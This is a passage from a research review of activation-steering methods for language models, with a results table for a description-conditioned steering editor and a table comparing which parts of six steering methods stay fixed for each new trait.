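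| Description only | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| Description and text of the prompt | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| Description and activations for the prompt | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Ordinary prompting, for comparison | 0.762 | 1.091 |

Access to the activations made a large difference, which supports IDEEA's idea that the best push depends on the input. The full version did not match prompting, but on unseen descriptions it beat ReFT-r1, a method that trains a separate vector for every concept and scored 0.509 and 0.630 on concepts it had trained on.

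Performance on unseen descriptions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training descriptions, so further gains would need many more descriptions. The descriptions came from labels for autoencoder features, and one example is a request for output in C++ syntax, so the results may not apply to ideology.

### What stayed fixed and what changed

The table shows which parts of each method the researchers reused and which they chose again for a new axis or trait. It leaves out tests for side effects, which researchers have to repeat every time, as the results of Siu and colleagues show.

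| Method | Kept fixed | New data | Heads, layers or features | Strength | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEEA | Clustering, matching and the two choice rules | Contrast texts for each axis | Probes rank the heads; a search sets the number of heads and groups | Searched for each task | A different test for each task |
| LocUS | Rules for finding words, selecting heads and restricting the push | Contrast texts; sometimes a hand-edited word list | Selected automatically | Searched within fixed limits on MMLU and perplexity | Classifiers for toxicity and sentiment, an LLM judge for sycophancy |
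| NeuroSteer | The autoencoder and the rule for ranking features | Labelled texts for each axis | Same layer, new features | Different for each axis | Classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, an LLM judge for stance and politeness |
| Painless Activation Steering | Construction of the contrast from the model's answers | A dataset with an answer key | Layer searched for each task | Searched for each task | Accuracy on the same kind of questions |
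| Persona-vector audit | The recipe, the judge model and the cutoffs | A description, instructions and questions for each trait | Several layers tested for every trait | Same range for every trait | Same 0–100 scale, with a new scoring guide |
| HyperSteer | The trained editor | One description | Same layer | Set by the vector the editor produces | Same three ratings for every concept |
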